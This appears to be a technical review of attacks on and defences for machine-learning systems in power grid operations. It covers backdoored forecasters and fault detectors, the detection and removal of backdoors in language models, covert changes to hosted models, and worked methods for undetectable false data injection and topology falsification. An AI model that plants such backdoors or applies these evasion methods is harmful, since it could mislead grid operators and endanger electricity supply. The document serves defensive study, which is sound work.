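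A file that can't be rebuilt from its published settings isn't necessarily suspect. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files exactly after supplying two missing settings. But without an exact match, a checker has to decide which differences are harmless. In their tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights and stay within the normal variation between untampered builds, and their statistical test did not detect a more targeted edit. A utility can avoid the problem by doing its own compression of the signed original, then testing and signing the copy it will run.

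A language model also comes with templates and configuration files that shape the text it receives. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing only the weights leaves these files open to an attacker, while signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs blocks the attack. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery*, verification at download is still manual. Even a fully signed bundle depends on outside software, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists compromised libraries and drivers among the remaining gaps. It also notes that there is no efficient way to tie a model cryptographically to the data it learned from.

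### Registries and trial release

A write-once registry stores each approved version of a model so that nobody can overwrite it. In the design of Rashid and colleagues, the system signs a model as soon as it passes its tests and immediately puts it in such a registry, so an attacker has no chance to swap the file between testing and installation. The registry also keeps an earlier version to return to, which helps only if that version was clean. It does not protect a control-room computer that loads its model from somewhere else.

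The same design includes a trial release, in which the new model handles 5 to 10 per cent of live readings while the old one handles the rest. The design automatically restores the old model if the new one's outputs drift too far from what engineers expect or break a physical limit, such as a predicted frequency outside 59 to 61 hertz on a 60-hertz grid or a dispatch instruction above a plant's rated capacity. Rashid and colleagues tested this design on paper by working through an invented attack, and nobody has yet reported how it performs in a control room.

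Trial release should catch a corrupted file or a crude substitution, because those produce strange outputs on ordinary days. But the backdoored forecaster for bus 3 would pass, because its forecast of 165 MW breaks no physical limit and the attacker has no reason to send the trigger during the trial.

### How many tests would find a trigger?

Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction p of test inputs. One randomly chosen test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

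(1 − p)ⁿ

A 95 per cent chance of catching the trigger takes roughly 3/p tests, where p is the chance that any one test sets it off. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests. With 1,000 tests the chance of catching it is below 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 63 per cent.

A forecaster that runs every 15 minutes makes 96 forecasts a day, so 30,000 forecasts cover about ten months of data. Even that overstates the protection, because consecutive forecasts share most of their input and 30,000 of them contain far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. The calculation also assumes that the tester immediately recognises a wrong forecast caused by tampering, although untampered models make errors too.

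The attacker also chooses p. A trigger that never occurs in historical data has p = 0, and tests on that kind of data will miss it no matter how many are run, so testers would have to search for the trigger itself.

### GridTroj

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe GridTroj, such a backdoor for grid forecasting, which they built in simulation. It targets forecasting models for solar panels and other small resources on distribution networks. They designed it to cause the worst possible operating decisions rather than the largest forecast errors.

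Chen and colleagues tested it on three operating tasks. Voltage control adjusts transformers and other devices to keep voltages within 5 per cent of their nominal value and to limit losses. Economic dispatch schedules batteries and purchases from the wider grid. The third task combines these two and adds electric vehicle charging. They ran each task on standard test networks of 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses, with 200 scenarios for each combination. Software made decisions from the forecast, and the researchers applied those decisions to what actually happened in the scenario. The cost gap is the fraction by which the result was worse than the best achievable with perfect foresight, so 0.110 means 11 per cent worse. The averages over the four networks were as follows.

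| Task | Cost gap, clean model | Cost gap, backdoor triggered | Limit violations, clean model | Limit violations, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.124% | 0.795% |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.066% | 0.278% |
| Combined, with vehicle charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.142% | 0.483% |

The "cost" in voltage control is a score that combines power losses with penalties for out-of-range voltages, so it doesn't translate directly into money. Violations in that task rose about sixfold but stayed below 1 per cent. On these figures, the backdoor makes the network much more expensive to run and somewhat less safe, but is far from causing a blackout.

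The results were worse in one worked case on the 33-bus network, where the triggered model forecast too much solar power. The batteries didn't charge enough beforehand, so the network had to buy power at peak prices, and evening vehicle charging was cut or interrupted. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator couldn't reduce vehicle charging in real time, the software found no workable schedule. But the trigger hardly changed the transformer and capacitor settings.

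The backdoored model's average error on clean inputs was 4 to 16 per cent higher than a clean model's, depending on the network. A utility would see that difference only if it had a clean version of the same model to compare.

Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did no better. Researchers rate detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a tampered example a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the two detectors scored 0.504 and 0.505 against GridTroj, compared with 0.782 and 0.821 against an older, cruder poisoning method. Simple physical checks exposed some earlier backdoors, which could produce solar output at night, but found almost nothing wrong with GridTroj. Xiang and colleagues got similar results with their own backdoor, because its triggers resembled real data. They confirmed that the detectors were working by testing them on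 data with an obvious shift, most of which the detectors caught.

The attack requires a good deal of access. The attacker must poison the training data or supply the trained model and then, perhaps months later, get the trigger into the live readings. GridTroj also assumes that the attacker can observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the optimisation software, but not how the model works inside. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because customers and outside vendors run many of the small resources and their data links.

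An attacker who can alter live readings could also mislead a sound model without a backdoor. In voltage control, such an attack produced a gap of 0.289, about a third of GridTroj's. The comparison isn't quite fair because that attack ran against an older type of forecaster, but it suggests that the extra work of planting a backdoor gives the attacker a much larger effect from a change that detectors don't see.

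### A model that misses faults

Backdoors can also hide a problem from the people who would fix it. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a model that matches a snapshot of a distribution network to a written description of the fault and its location. They trained it on simulated voltage faults on the 123-bus test network, with and without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model classified faults as normal operation.

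On clean data, the poisoned model's accuracy was 0.84, against 0.87 for the clean model. The attack worked with 10 per cent of the training samples poisoned and became more reliable as that share rose. Ten per cent is a lot for an outsider to falsify, but whoever trains the model could do it easily. The study assumes that the attacker has access to the training data or the supply chain, has partial knowledge of the model, and has compromised some of the devices that feed it data during both training and operation. Relays would still trip on a short circuit because they don't rely on such a model. But a voltage that is too high or too low may not trip anything, and crews would then depend on the model to alert them.

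### Finding and removing backdoors

Most backdoor defences were developed for image classification and work poorly on forecasting models. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them to forecasting in *TimeGuard* and found two main reasons for failure. First, a forecasting model reads many series at once, such as one for each meter, and a backdoor may affect only a few, so defences that filter whole samples are assessing mostly clean data. Second, other defences look for samples that the model learns unusually fast or slowly, but forecasting models soon fit poisoned samples about as well as clean ones. Among the three defences that inspect inputs while the model is running, the highest AUC was 0.614.

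Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TimeGuard, assesses each series separately. It starts training on the stretches of data that look most trustworthy and gradually adds more. On road-traffic data, they measured the distance between the triggered forecast and the one the attacker wanted. Against the strongest attack, this distance was 14.2 without a defence, 22.4 with the best older method and 39.3 with TimeGuard. TimeGuard raised the error on clean data only from 17.6 to 18.0. Because it works during training, it helps a utility or an honest vendor with poisoned data, but not a utility that receives a finished model from a dishonest vendor.

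That utility could try to clean the model after delivery. Xiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of electricity-transformer data and one of weather data. Pruning, which removes the parts of a model that barely activate on clean inputs, eliminated between 12 and 34 per cent of the backdoor's effect, even though it cut 90 per cent of the channels in one layer, evidently because the backdoor used the same channels as ordinary forecasting. Retraining on 5 per cent of the original data removed 52 per cent of the effect on one transformer set and 18 per cent on the other. Pruning followed by retraining on half of the data removed 96 and 98 per cent, but this repeats much of the work the utility paid someone else to do. Accuracy on clean data barely changed in each case, so the utility couldn't use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

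Defenders have had more success with large language models, which offer more to examine. A Microsoft scanner looks for memorised fragments of poisoned training text and works out candidate triggers from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoors in that test had a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. It also works only if the model reproduces some of its poisoned training data when generating text freely, and not every model does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 free samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter was related to the backdoor.

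*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method computes a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In tests on two small models, it ranked a correct fragment first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained the backdoor to evade it, recovery fell to 0 of 16 and the backdoor worked as well as before, so the first result applies to attackers who haven't adapted.

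Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites such detectors with AUCs above 0.99 on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. These results may not carry over to other backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors planted during a model's first, general training may run through its normal machinery, so their activity wouldn't look unusual. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that defenders with realistic access can recover some triggers, but it considers triggers that depend on the model's understanding of its situation, rather than on particular words, the most dangerous. For a grid agent, such a trigger might be a storm emergency, which wouldn't appear on a list of suspicious phrases.

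### Models that run at a vendor

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered standing instructions on three occasions. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). These changes didn't require altering the model's weights, so a customer couldn't have detected them by checking a signed copy of the weights.

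Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap test for changes in hosted models. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next word fragments along with the answer. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and checked whether the probabilities had changed by more than they usually fluctuate. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training. It cost about 14 cents a year per model at the prices of the time.

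They followed 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the providers. Of the four companies whose reactions they describe, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The test can't distinguish a new backdoor from new hardware. It also works only where the service returns probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23 per cent of the models they could reach did so. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the query.

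A provider can also send some requests to a different model, usually to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that this cannot be detected from any single answer, and that earlier audits, when set to tolerate honest differences in configuration, had no power to detect substitution of 10 per cent of requests from a sample of 200. For agents, the choice of action may identify the model better than its prose does. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a hosted agent test situations and compares the software functions it calls with those the genuine model would call. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. An audit like this establishes only which model is answering, so a genuine model with a backdoor would still pass.

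Utilities can address some of these risks in their vendor contracts. Joint guidance from CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to ask where a product's models run, to require notice when the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice, and to keep the ability to turn off AI features. It also advises asking whether the product can run on the operator's premises without a constant connection to the vendor. If so, the utility can hash, sign and keep the model file.

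## Falsified measurements and adversarial inputs

An attacker can mislead a forecasting model without tampering with it, by falsifying the readings it takes from meters and outside data services. The best-studied attack of this type, false data injection, predates machine learning in control rooms. The attacker alters several readings so that they still agree with one another, and state estimation then produces a wrong picture of the grid. Attackers can also use adversarial inputs against learned components, making small changes calculated to push a model's output in a chosen direction.

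### How a control room tests its readings

State estimation starts from the measurement equation

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown voltage angles (no longer a line's reactance) and e the meters' noise. The matrix H comes from the network model. Each of its rows gives the reading that a set of angles would produce at one meter. On the three-bus grid, set the angle at bus 3 to zero and choose units in which an angle difference of 1 across a line drives 1 MW along it. The three rows then say

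P₁₂ = θ₁ − θ₂
P₂₃ = θ₂
P₁₃ = θ₁

When bus 1 sends 150 MW to the town, θ₁ is 100 and θ₂ is 50.

Let W be a diagonal matrix that weights each reading by one over the variance of its noise. The weighted least-squares estimate of the angles is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

and the residual, r = z − Hx̂, is what remains unexplained. Bad-data detection divides each residual by its meter's typical noise, squares the results, adds them up and raises an alarm if the sum is above a threshold. With normally distributed noise, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of angles. The operator can therefore choose the threshold from an acceptable rate of false alarms. For three readings, two angles and a rate of 5 per cent, it is 3.84.

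Suppose each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 2 MW, and an attacker lowers only the reading on line 1–3, from 100 to 85 MW. The three flows must satisfy the loop relation P₁₂ + P₂₃ = P₁₃, but the readings now violate it by 15 MW. The estimator spreads this gap evenly, giving estimates of 45, 45 and 90 MW and a residual of 5 MW at every meter. The test sum is 3 × (5/2)², or 18.75, which triggers the alarm. With only these three meters, though, the operator can't tell which reading is false, because all three residuals are the same size.

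### A false picture without contradictions

The attacker does better by lowering the readings for lines 1–3 and 2–3 by 15 MW each. The readings become 50, 35 and 85 MW, so the loop relation holds exactly and the residual is zero. On an evening when the town draws 190 MW and nobody has started the plant beside it, the same change would make line 1–3 appear to carry 112 MW when it was actually overloaded at 127 MW.

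Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that such errors exist on any grid the equation describes. Let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors in the angles. The formula for x̂ turns Hc into exactly c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the true readings pass the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the example, c lowers both angles by 15.

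An attacker can also exploit the test's tolerance for noise. On the three-bus grid, the threshold corresponds to a loop gap of about 6.8 MW, so anyone could lower the reading on line 1–3 by 6 MW and usually go undetected. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed that attackers who can't construct a perfectly consistent error can still shift the estimate this way.

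Control rooms usually meter injections too, meaning the net power entering the grid at each bus. Those readings must also agree with the flows.

| Flow readings | Line 1–2 (MW) | Line 2–3 (MW) | Line 1–3 (MW) | Loop gap (MW) | Injections these flows require at buses 1, 2 and 3 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150, 0, −150 |
| One reading lowered | 50 | 50 | 85 | 15 | No consistent set |
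| Two readings lowered | 50 | 35 | 85 | 0 | 135, −15, −120 |
| All three lowered in proportion | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 | 0 | 127.5, 0, −127.5 |

To get the two-line change past injection meters, the attacker must also falsify all three of them. Even then, the readings show a 15 MW load at bus 2, where the operator knows there is none. The only falsifications consistent with no load at bus 2 make the whole transfer look smaller or larger, as in the last row. The attacker must then change the readings for all three flows, the generator's output and the town's demand, and a phone call to the power plant could still expose the attack.

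### What the attacker has to know and reach

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can change the readings from the right meters. The number of meters needed depends on the grid. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that 10 compromised meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen angle.

Their 2011 article describes the obstacles. The configuration of a grid changes often, through planned maintenance and unplanned outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong even when the statistics look normal. The direct-current equations also become inaccurate on large grids, where an error calculated from them may have little effect. With full alternating-current equations, written z = h(x) + e,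 the undetectable error is h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). To calculate it, the attacker must know the grid's present state as well as its layout.

Attackers are unlikely to succeed by guessing. *GenAI-FDIA*, by Razzaque and Hira (2026), uses a 14-bus test grid with 54 readings and 13 unknown angles. Errors consistent with the grid's equations fill only 13 of the 54 dimensions in which the readings can vary, so a large random error almost certainly raises the residual. But software can learn the pattern from past readings, which already obey those equations. Razzaque and Hira trained 20 generative models to produce false data for this grid. At least 86.6 per cent of each model's output passed the residual test, and success fell measurably when the models received less information about the network. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who use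 such learned patterns to find combinations of angles that barely affect any reading. A false change no larger than ordinary noise can then shift the estimate a long way. The researchers call this a worst case and expect the attack to weaken if the attacker has little history, old data or access to only some of the meters.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with more realistic limits. The researchers simulated a 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand based on data from PJM, and put sensors at only some of the buses. The attacker can read and alter only the compromised sensors, and knows neither the network model nor the detectors. The attack software learns from past readings roughly how power depends on voltage angles and magnitudes, then generates false readings that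 look like normal operation. The researchers tested the attack with 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the sensors compromised.

Averaged over those four levels, the false readings evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84 per cent of the time and the standard chi-squared test 83 per cent of the time. They distorted the control centre's view of where demand lay by 22 per cent. On a score that combines stealth and impact, the attack reached 18.7 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for the best of seven older methods. These averages include the case in which the attacker controls every sensor. When the attacker controls fewer, the untouched meters can reveal the attack, because a line's flow measured at an uncompromised substation may contradict the false injection reported at a neighbouring one. Continuing the attack also raises the risk of detection. If each hour were an independent trial, an 84 per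 cent chance of evading a detector once would leave about an 18 per cent chance of evading it for ten hours in a row.

### Many small errors in the same direction

A demand forecaster is vulnerable in a different way, because most of its inputs don't have to satisfy a power-flow equation. The toy forecaster had a single input, but real ones have dozens or hundreds. Suppose a larger model for bus 3 takes the last 96 quarter-hourly demand figures and multiplies each by a weight of either +0.2 or −0.2. If every figure contains a random error of about 1 MW, most of the errors cancel, and the forecast moves by roughly 0.2 × √96, or 2 MW. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can shift each figure by 1 MW in whichever direction lowers the forecast. The effects then add up, and the forecast falls by 0.2 × 96, or about 19 MW.

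On the 35 °C day when the town needs 195 MW, that change lowers the forecast to 176 MW, just below the level at which dispatch would start the plant near the town. None of the 96 altered figures differs from its true value by much more than ordinary noise. The advantage of deliberate changes over random error grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is why models with many inputs are vulnerable to changes too small for a person to notice.

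In a neural network, the effect of each input varies with the others, but the attacker still looks for the change Δx that moves the output furthest while staying below a size limit ε. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the best direction for this change, and one without a copy can often approximate it by querying the model and observing its outputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration (2025)* notes that utilities increasingly run load forecasters on cloud platforms, where an attacker can query them without breaking into the utility's network. It considers attacks through publicly sourced inputs such as weather data. After a blackout, crews use demand forecasts to decide how much load to reconnect at each step, so a falsified temperature could disrupt the restoration plan.

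An attacker can also corrupt the weather forecast before it reaches the utility. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) demonstrates an attack on AI weather models of the same type as Google DeepMind's GenCast. Carefully chosen false observations altered forecasts of extreme weather while hardly changing the statistics of the input. A utility that authenticates its weather supplier can still receive a forecast built on such observations.

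### When physics limits the attacker

Attackers can try to fool machine-learning detectors of false data injection with adversarial inputs, but the physics of the grid makes this harder. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, compare a standard adversarial method on two tasks. With an image classifier, slightly stronger changes quickly produce wrong labels while the picture looks much the same. With a detector of false grid readings, the changes raise the residual above its threshold before they reliably fool the detector, so the older residual test catches attacks that the detector misses.

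Attackers can get around this by giving the disguise the form Hc, which leaves the residual unchanged. But the disguise also changes the estimate, and may undo part of the error the attacker wanted to introduce. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that disguises that succeed more often generally preserve less of the original attack. On the three-bus grid, once the operator knows that bus 2 has no load, a consistent disguise can only change the size of the false transfer.

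Weather feeds, market prices and public generation forecasts have no such protection. A utility can reject implausible values, such as solar output at midnight or negative demand, but a plausibility check would not catch a temperature of 33 °C in place of 35 °C. Customers' meters are partly protected because their total should match the flow measured at the substation, after losses. However, an attacker can raise some readings and lower others without changing the total.

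### How much harm a wrong forecast does

In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) traced a falsified input to the financial loss it caused. They trained a 374,000-parameter neural network to predict German day-ahead electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, plus the previous day's prices. The data covered 2023 and 2024, with November 2024 kept for testing. Simulated factories with different amounts of flexibility then scheduled production around the predicted prices.

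The attacker in this study had full knowledge of the price model and tried to reverse the day's price pattern, so that a factory would buy power at the most expensive hours. The researchers excluded obvious changes to the input data, such as solar output at night. When the changes were too small for a person to notice, the factories still kept about 90 per cent of what they saved by being flexible. Larger changes could eliminate the savings.

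Kortmann and Cramer also found that the direction of the false changes mattered more than their size, because only some price errors change a factory's schedule. Likewise, a 19 MW error in the forecast for bus 3 does nothing when the town needs 120 MW, but overloads a line when it needs 195 MW. A study that reports only forecast errors may therefore overstate or understate the danger. Kortmann and Cramer targeted only the forecast, and they argue that later tests should build the scheduling problem into the attack, which would probably make it more damaging. Their result concerns the financial effect on factories, but earlier research they review found that manipulated solar and wind forecasts could cause high losses and possible instability on the grid itself.

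### Securing sensors and checking loops

The most direct defence is to protect enough meters that an attacker cannot falsify the other readings without creating an inconsistency. The protected readings must determine every angle on their own. On the three-bus grid, the flow meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3 are enough, and if the operator uses the fact that bus 2 has no load, the meter on line 1–3 is enough. A 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, so complete protection takes up to 299 secured readings. Utilities could replace older equipment with devices that encrypt their data, or install phasor measurement units, which use precise time signals to measure voltage angles directly. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) note in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that such upgrades are expensive. Encryption also protects a reading only on its way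 to the control centre. An attacker who has loaded new firmware onto an RTU, as the intruders in Poland did, can make it encrypt false readings.

Checks based on physics cost less because they use existing meters. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop relation of the triangle to larger grids. Its software breaks the network into its shortest independent loops and learns from past readings how the flows around each one relate. This requires data on which lines connect, but not their exact reactances. Each loop is a separate local check, and combining them detected smaller attacks under more noise than single loops did. Loop checks are useful against attackers who have learned the network only approximately. They can't detect an exact Hc, which satisfies every loop, and they can't be used on the many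 distribution feeders that branch like a tree and so have no loops.

### Training on attacks and repairing inputs

Physics offers few checks on a forecasting model, so most defences work on the model or its input. In adversarial training, engineers generate attacked examples and train the model to give the right answer anyway. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting (2026)* reports that further training on data of which only about 1 per cent was attacked consistently reduced forecast errors under attack, on general forecasting benchmarks. But adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate when it is not under attack. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting that found this loss alongside the gain in robustness. A utility would have to accept the loss in every forecast to protect against an attack that may never come.

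*Detect, Repair and Audit*, by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes a defense that cleans the forecaster's input without changing the forecaster. They worked with forecasters based on large pre-trained models, which are expensive to retrain, and assumed an attacker who controls some meters and can query the forecaster. Six small models each score one type of evidence, such as how well the forecaster predicts the latest part of its own input from the earlier part. A seventh combines their scores and accepts or rejects the readings. When it rejects them, the software finds a similar clean stretch in the same customer's history and uses it to smooth out the suspicious changes, so the forecaster still has usable input.

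In tests on three energy datasets with two attack methods, the best version always scored above 0.91 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real. Repair removed up to 83 per cent of the error that the attack had added to the input. The whole process took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, which is negligible for a forecaster that runs every 15 minutes. One weakness is that the software adds each accepted reading to the trusted history it uses to judge later ones, so an attacker who changes the readings slowly enough might shift that history too.

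Defences that stay the same after installation do badly against attackers who study them. Chen and colleagues tested four such defences for detectors of false grid readings, including two versions of adversarial training, on simulated grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. The attacker knew the current detector completely and could recalculate how to disguise the false readings after each change to it. The four defences detected none of the disguised attacks on any grid. Their accuracy on undisguised data was still between 89 and 99 per cent, so a utility that tested only with ordinary false data would have seen no problem.

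### Changing the grid to expose false data

An operator can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date by changing H, using devices that adjust the reactance of some lines. Suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 1–3 by 10 per cent without the attacker knowing. The loop relation becomes P₁₂ + P₂₃ = 1.1 × P₁₃. If the attacker still lowers the readings for lines 2–3 and 1–3 by 15 MW each, the left side falls by 15 MW and the right side by 16.5 MW, which leaves a gap of 1.5 MW.

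Meter noise of 2 MW would hide a gap that small. The reactance would have to rise by more than half before this attack alone crossed the threshold. Large changes in reactance push power onto routes that are worse for the grid as a whole, and operators have to run more expensive plants to keep every line within its limits. On the 14-bus grid, the residual test detected more than 99 per cent of the disguised attacks only when Chen and colleagues made changes that raised generation costs by 1.6 per cent. With much smaller changes and no learned detector, it caught 9 per cent.

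They then combined the small reactance changes with a moving learned defence, in which the operator trains ten versions of the detector, each from a slightly different starting point and on different examples, and lets them vote. A disguise calculated for one version often fails against the others. The ten detectors alone caught up to 94.2 per cent of the disguised attacks. With the reactance changes, they caught more than 99 per cent, and generation costs rose by only 0.1 per cent. For a grid that spends a billion dollars a year on generation, the difference between the two cost figures is 15 million dollars a year. The combination also cut training time on the 14-bus grid from 64 minutes to 26, because only one of the ten detectors needed adversarial training, rather than six.

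These costs assume that the reactance devices are already on the lines, and the detection rates come from simulated readings. The rates also depend on the attacker not knowing the new settings, since Chen and colleagues modeled an attacker who knows only the old reactances and the old detector. They cite estimates that changing the settings every few hours is enough to stay ahead of an attacker who tries to infer them from readings, but an intruder inside the control network could look them up. The operator must also update its own network model with every change, or the residual test will start to reject true readings.

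## Altered topology data

In topology falsification, an attacker alters the records of which equipment connects to which. Unlike falsified readings, this makes the operator's equations wrong, because it changes the matrix H. Even true readings can then lead to a wrong estimate and bad switching advice. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) described this as a recent line of research, since most earlier attack models assumed that the topology never changes.

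### From switch positions to equations

Lines, generators and loads connect through breakers and switches to a substation's busbars, which are heavy metal conductors. A program called the topology processor combines the reported switch positions with a stored list of what each switch connects, and treats everything joined by closed switches as one bus. Operators can split a substation into two buses by connecting its equipment to different busbars, as van der Sar and colleagues explain. One wrongly reported switch position can therefore change the number of buses as well as lines.

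Zhang (2015), in *Topology Attacks on Power System Operation and Consequences Analysis*, represents each line's status as a number s, which is 1 for closed and 0 for open, and multiplies the line's equation by it. On the three-bus grid, the flow on line 1–2 becomes

P₁₂ = s₁₂(θ₁ − θ₂)

State estimation, the N-1 test and dispatch all use the result, so a single wrong status affects all three.

Other parts of the network model don't come from live signals. Engineers enter each line's reactance and rating from equipment records. Crews operate some switches by hand, and someone has to enter the new position afterwards.

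### Wrong records without an attack

Haghshenas and Naeini (2024), in *Resilient Temporal GCN for Smart Grid State Estimation Under Topology Inaccuracies*, list ordinary causes of wrong topology data, including failed sensors, noisy communication links and unrecorded line trips. Li and colleagues add that in many modern control rooms the true H is partly unknown, out of date or changing. Neither paper gives an error rate, and a single figure would hide the big difference between a transmission breaker that reports its position every few seconds and a hand-operated switch on a rural feeder.

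A missing line status was one of several failures behind the August 2003 blackout, which affected 55 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. According to Zhang, a line in Ohio was out of service, but the regional operator learned of this too late. Without that information, the operator's state estimator could not find a solution, which left staff without a reliable picture of the grid. That failure was visible, but a wrong record does more lasting harm when the estimator still produces a plausible answer.

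### A hidden outage on the three-bus grid

Suppose bus 1 sends 180 MW to the town, the most that line 1–3 allows with all three lines closed. Line 1–2 is open, but the topology data shows it as closed. Line 1–3 then carries all 180 MW, 50 per cent above its 120 MW rating. The safe transfer has fallen to 120 MW, but dispatch will still allow 180 MW. If a relay then trips line 1–3, the town loses all its supply from bus 1.

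True readings would expose the false status. The meters read zero on lines 1–2 and 2–3 and 180 MW on line 1–3, which violates the loop relation by 180 MW. With 2 MW of meter noise, the sum in the residual test is 2,700, well above the alarm threshold of 3.84. But the alarm doesn't identify the status as the cause. In the procedure Zhang describes, the estimator discards the reading with the largest normalised residual and repeats the estimate, so it may discard true readings and keep the false status.

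To keep line 1–2 hidden, an attacker therefore has to make the readings fit the false record. The attacker can do this in two ways on the three-bus grid.

| Readings sent to the control centre | Line 1–2 (MW) | Line 2–3 (MW) | Line 1–3 (MW) | Injections at buses 1, 2 and 3 (MW) | Fits "all lines closed"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180, 0, −180 | No |
| False, with the true voltage angles kept | 180 | 0 | 180 | 360, −180, −180 | Yes |
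| False, with the angles changed too | 60 | 60 | 120 | 180, 0, −180 | Yes |

If the attacker keeps the true angles, the generator appears to produce twice its real output and a 180 MW load appears at bus 2, which has no load. Changing the angles as well hides the attack much better. The injections then all match their true values, the flows add up, and line 1–3 appears to be exactly at its rating. The attacker has to falsify all three flow readings and one switch status.

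### The conditions for staying hidden

Let H̄ be the matrix for the false network. Apart from noise, the altered readings fit the false record if

z + a = H̄x′

for some set of angles x′, where a is the change the attacker makes to the readings. In other words, the readings must be ones that the false network could have produced. Whether an attacker can achieve this depends on which meters are within reach. Kim and Tong (2013), in *On Topology Attack of a Smart Grid*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for an undetectable attack to exist when the attacker can observe all meter and switch data. For attackers with only local information, they proposed an approximate method. They tested the attacks on networks of 14 and 118 buses and examined the effect on electricity prices.

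Zhang reports that Kim and Tong analysed only attacks that make a closed line appear open. These are easier than the reverse because the false flow on the line is zero and the attacker can work out the other changes from meters at its two ends. If 150 MW were flowing to the town and line 1–2 were falsely shown as open, the generator at bus 1 would appear to produce 100 MW and bus 2 would appear to supply another 50 MW. An operator who knows that bus 2 has no power plant would notice.

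To make an open line appear closed, the attacker has to invent a flow that matches the voltages at both ends. Zhang simulated this on a 24-bus test network with 38 lines, keeping the voltages and angles unchanged. The attacker needed access to at most 24 of the network's 192 readings, and the residual test raised alarms no more often than its normal 5 per cent false-alarm rate. But only eight of the lines were usable as targets. Falsifying the status of any other line would have appeared to split or join parts of the grid, put load at a bus that has none, or make a load negative. Zhang also assumed that attackers can't falsify a generator's output, because power plants communicate with the control centre directly.

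Even on those eight lines, only about 4 per cent of the 255 cases led to a lasting overload. In 60 per cent of the cases, the apparent load at some bus shifted by more than half, which an operator would probably question. No case with a load shift below 10 per cent caused an overload. Zhang then simulated attackers who take a line out of service and falsify both the topology and the angles, as in the last row of the table. These attackers could hide the outage with small load shifts and severely overload a chosen line.

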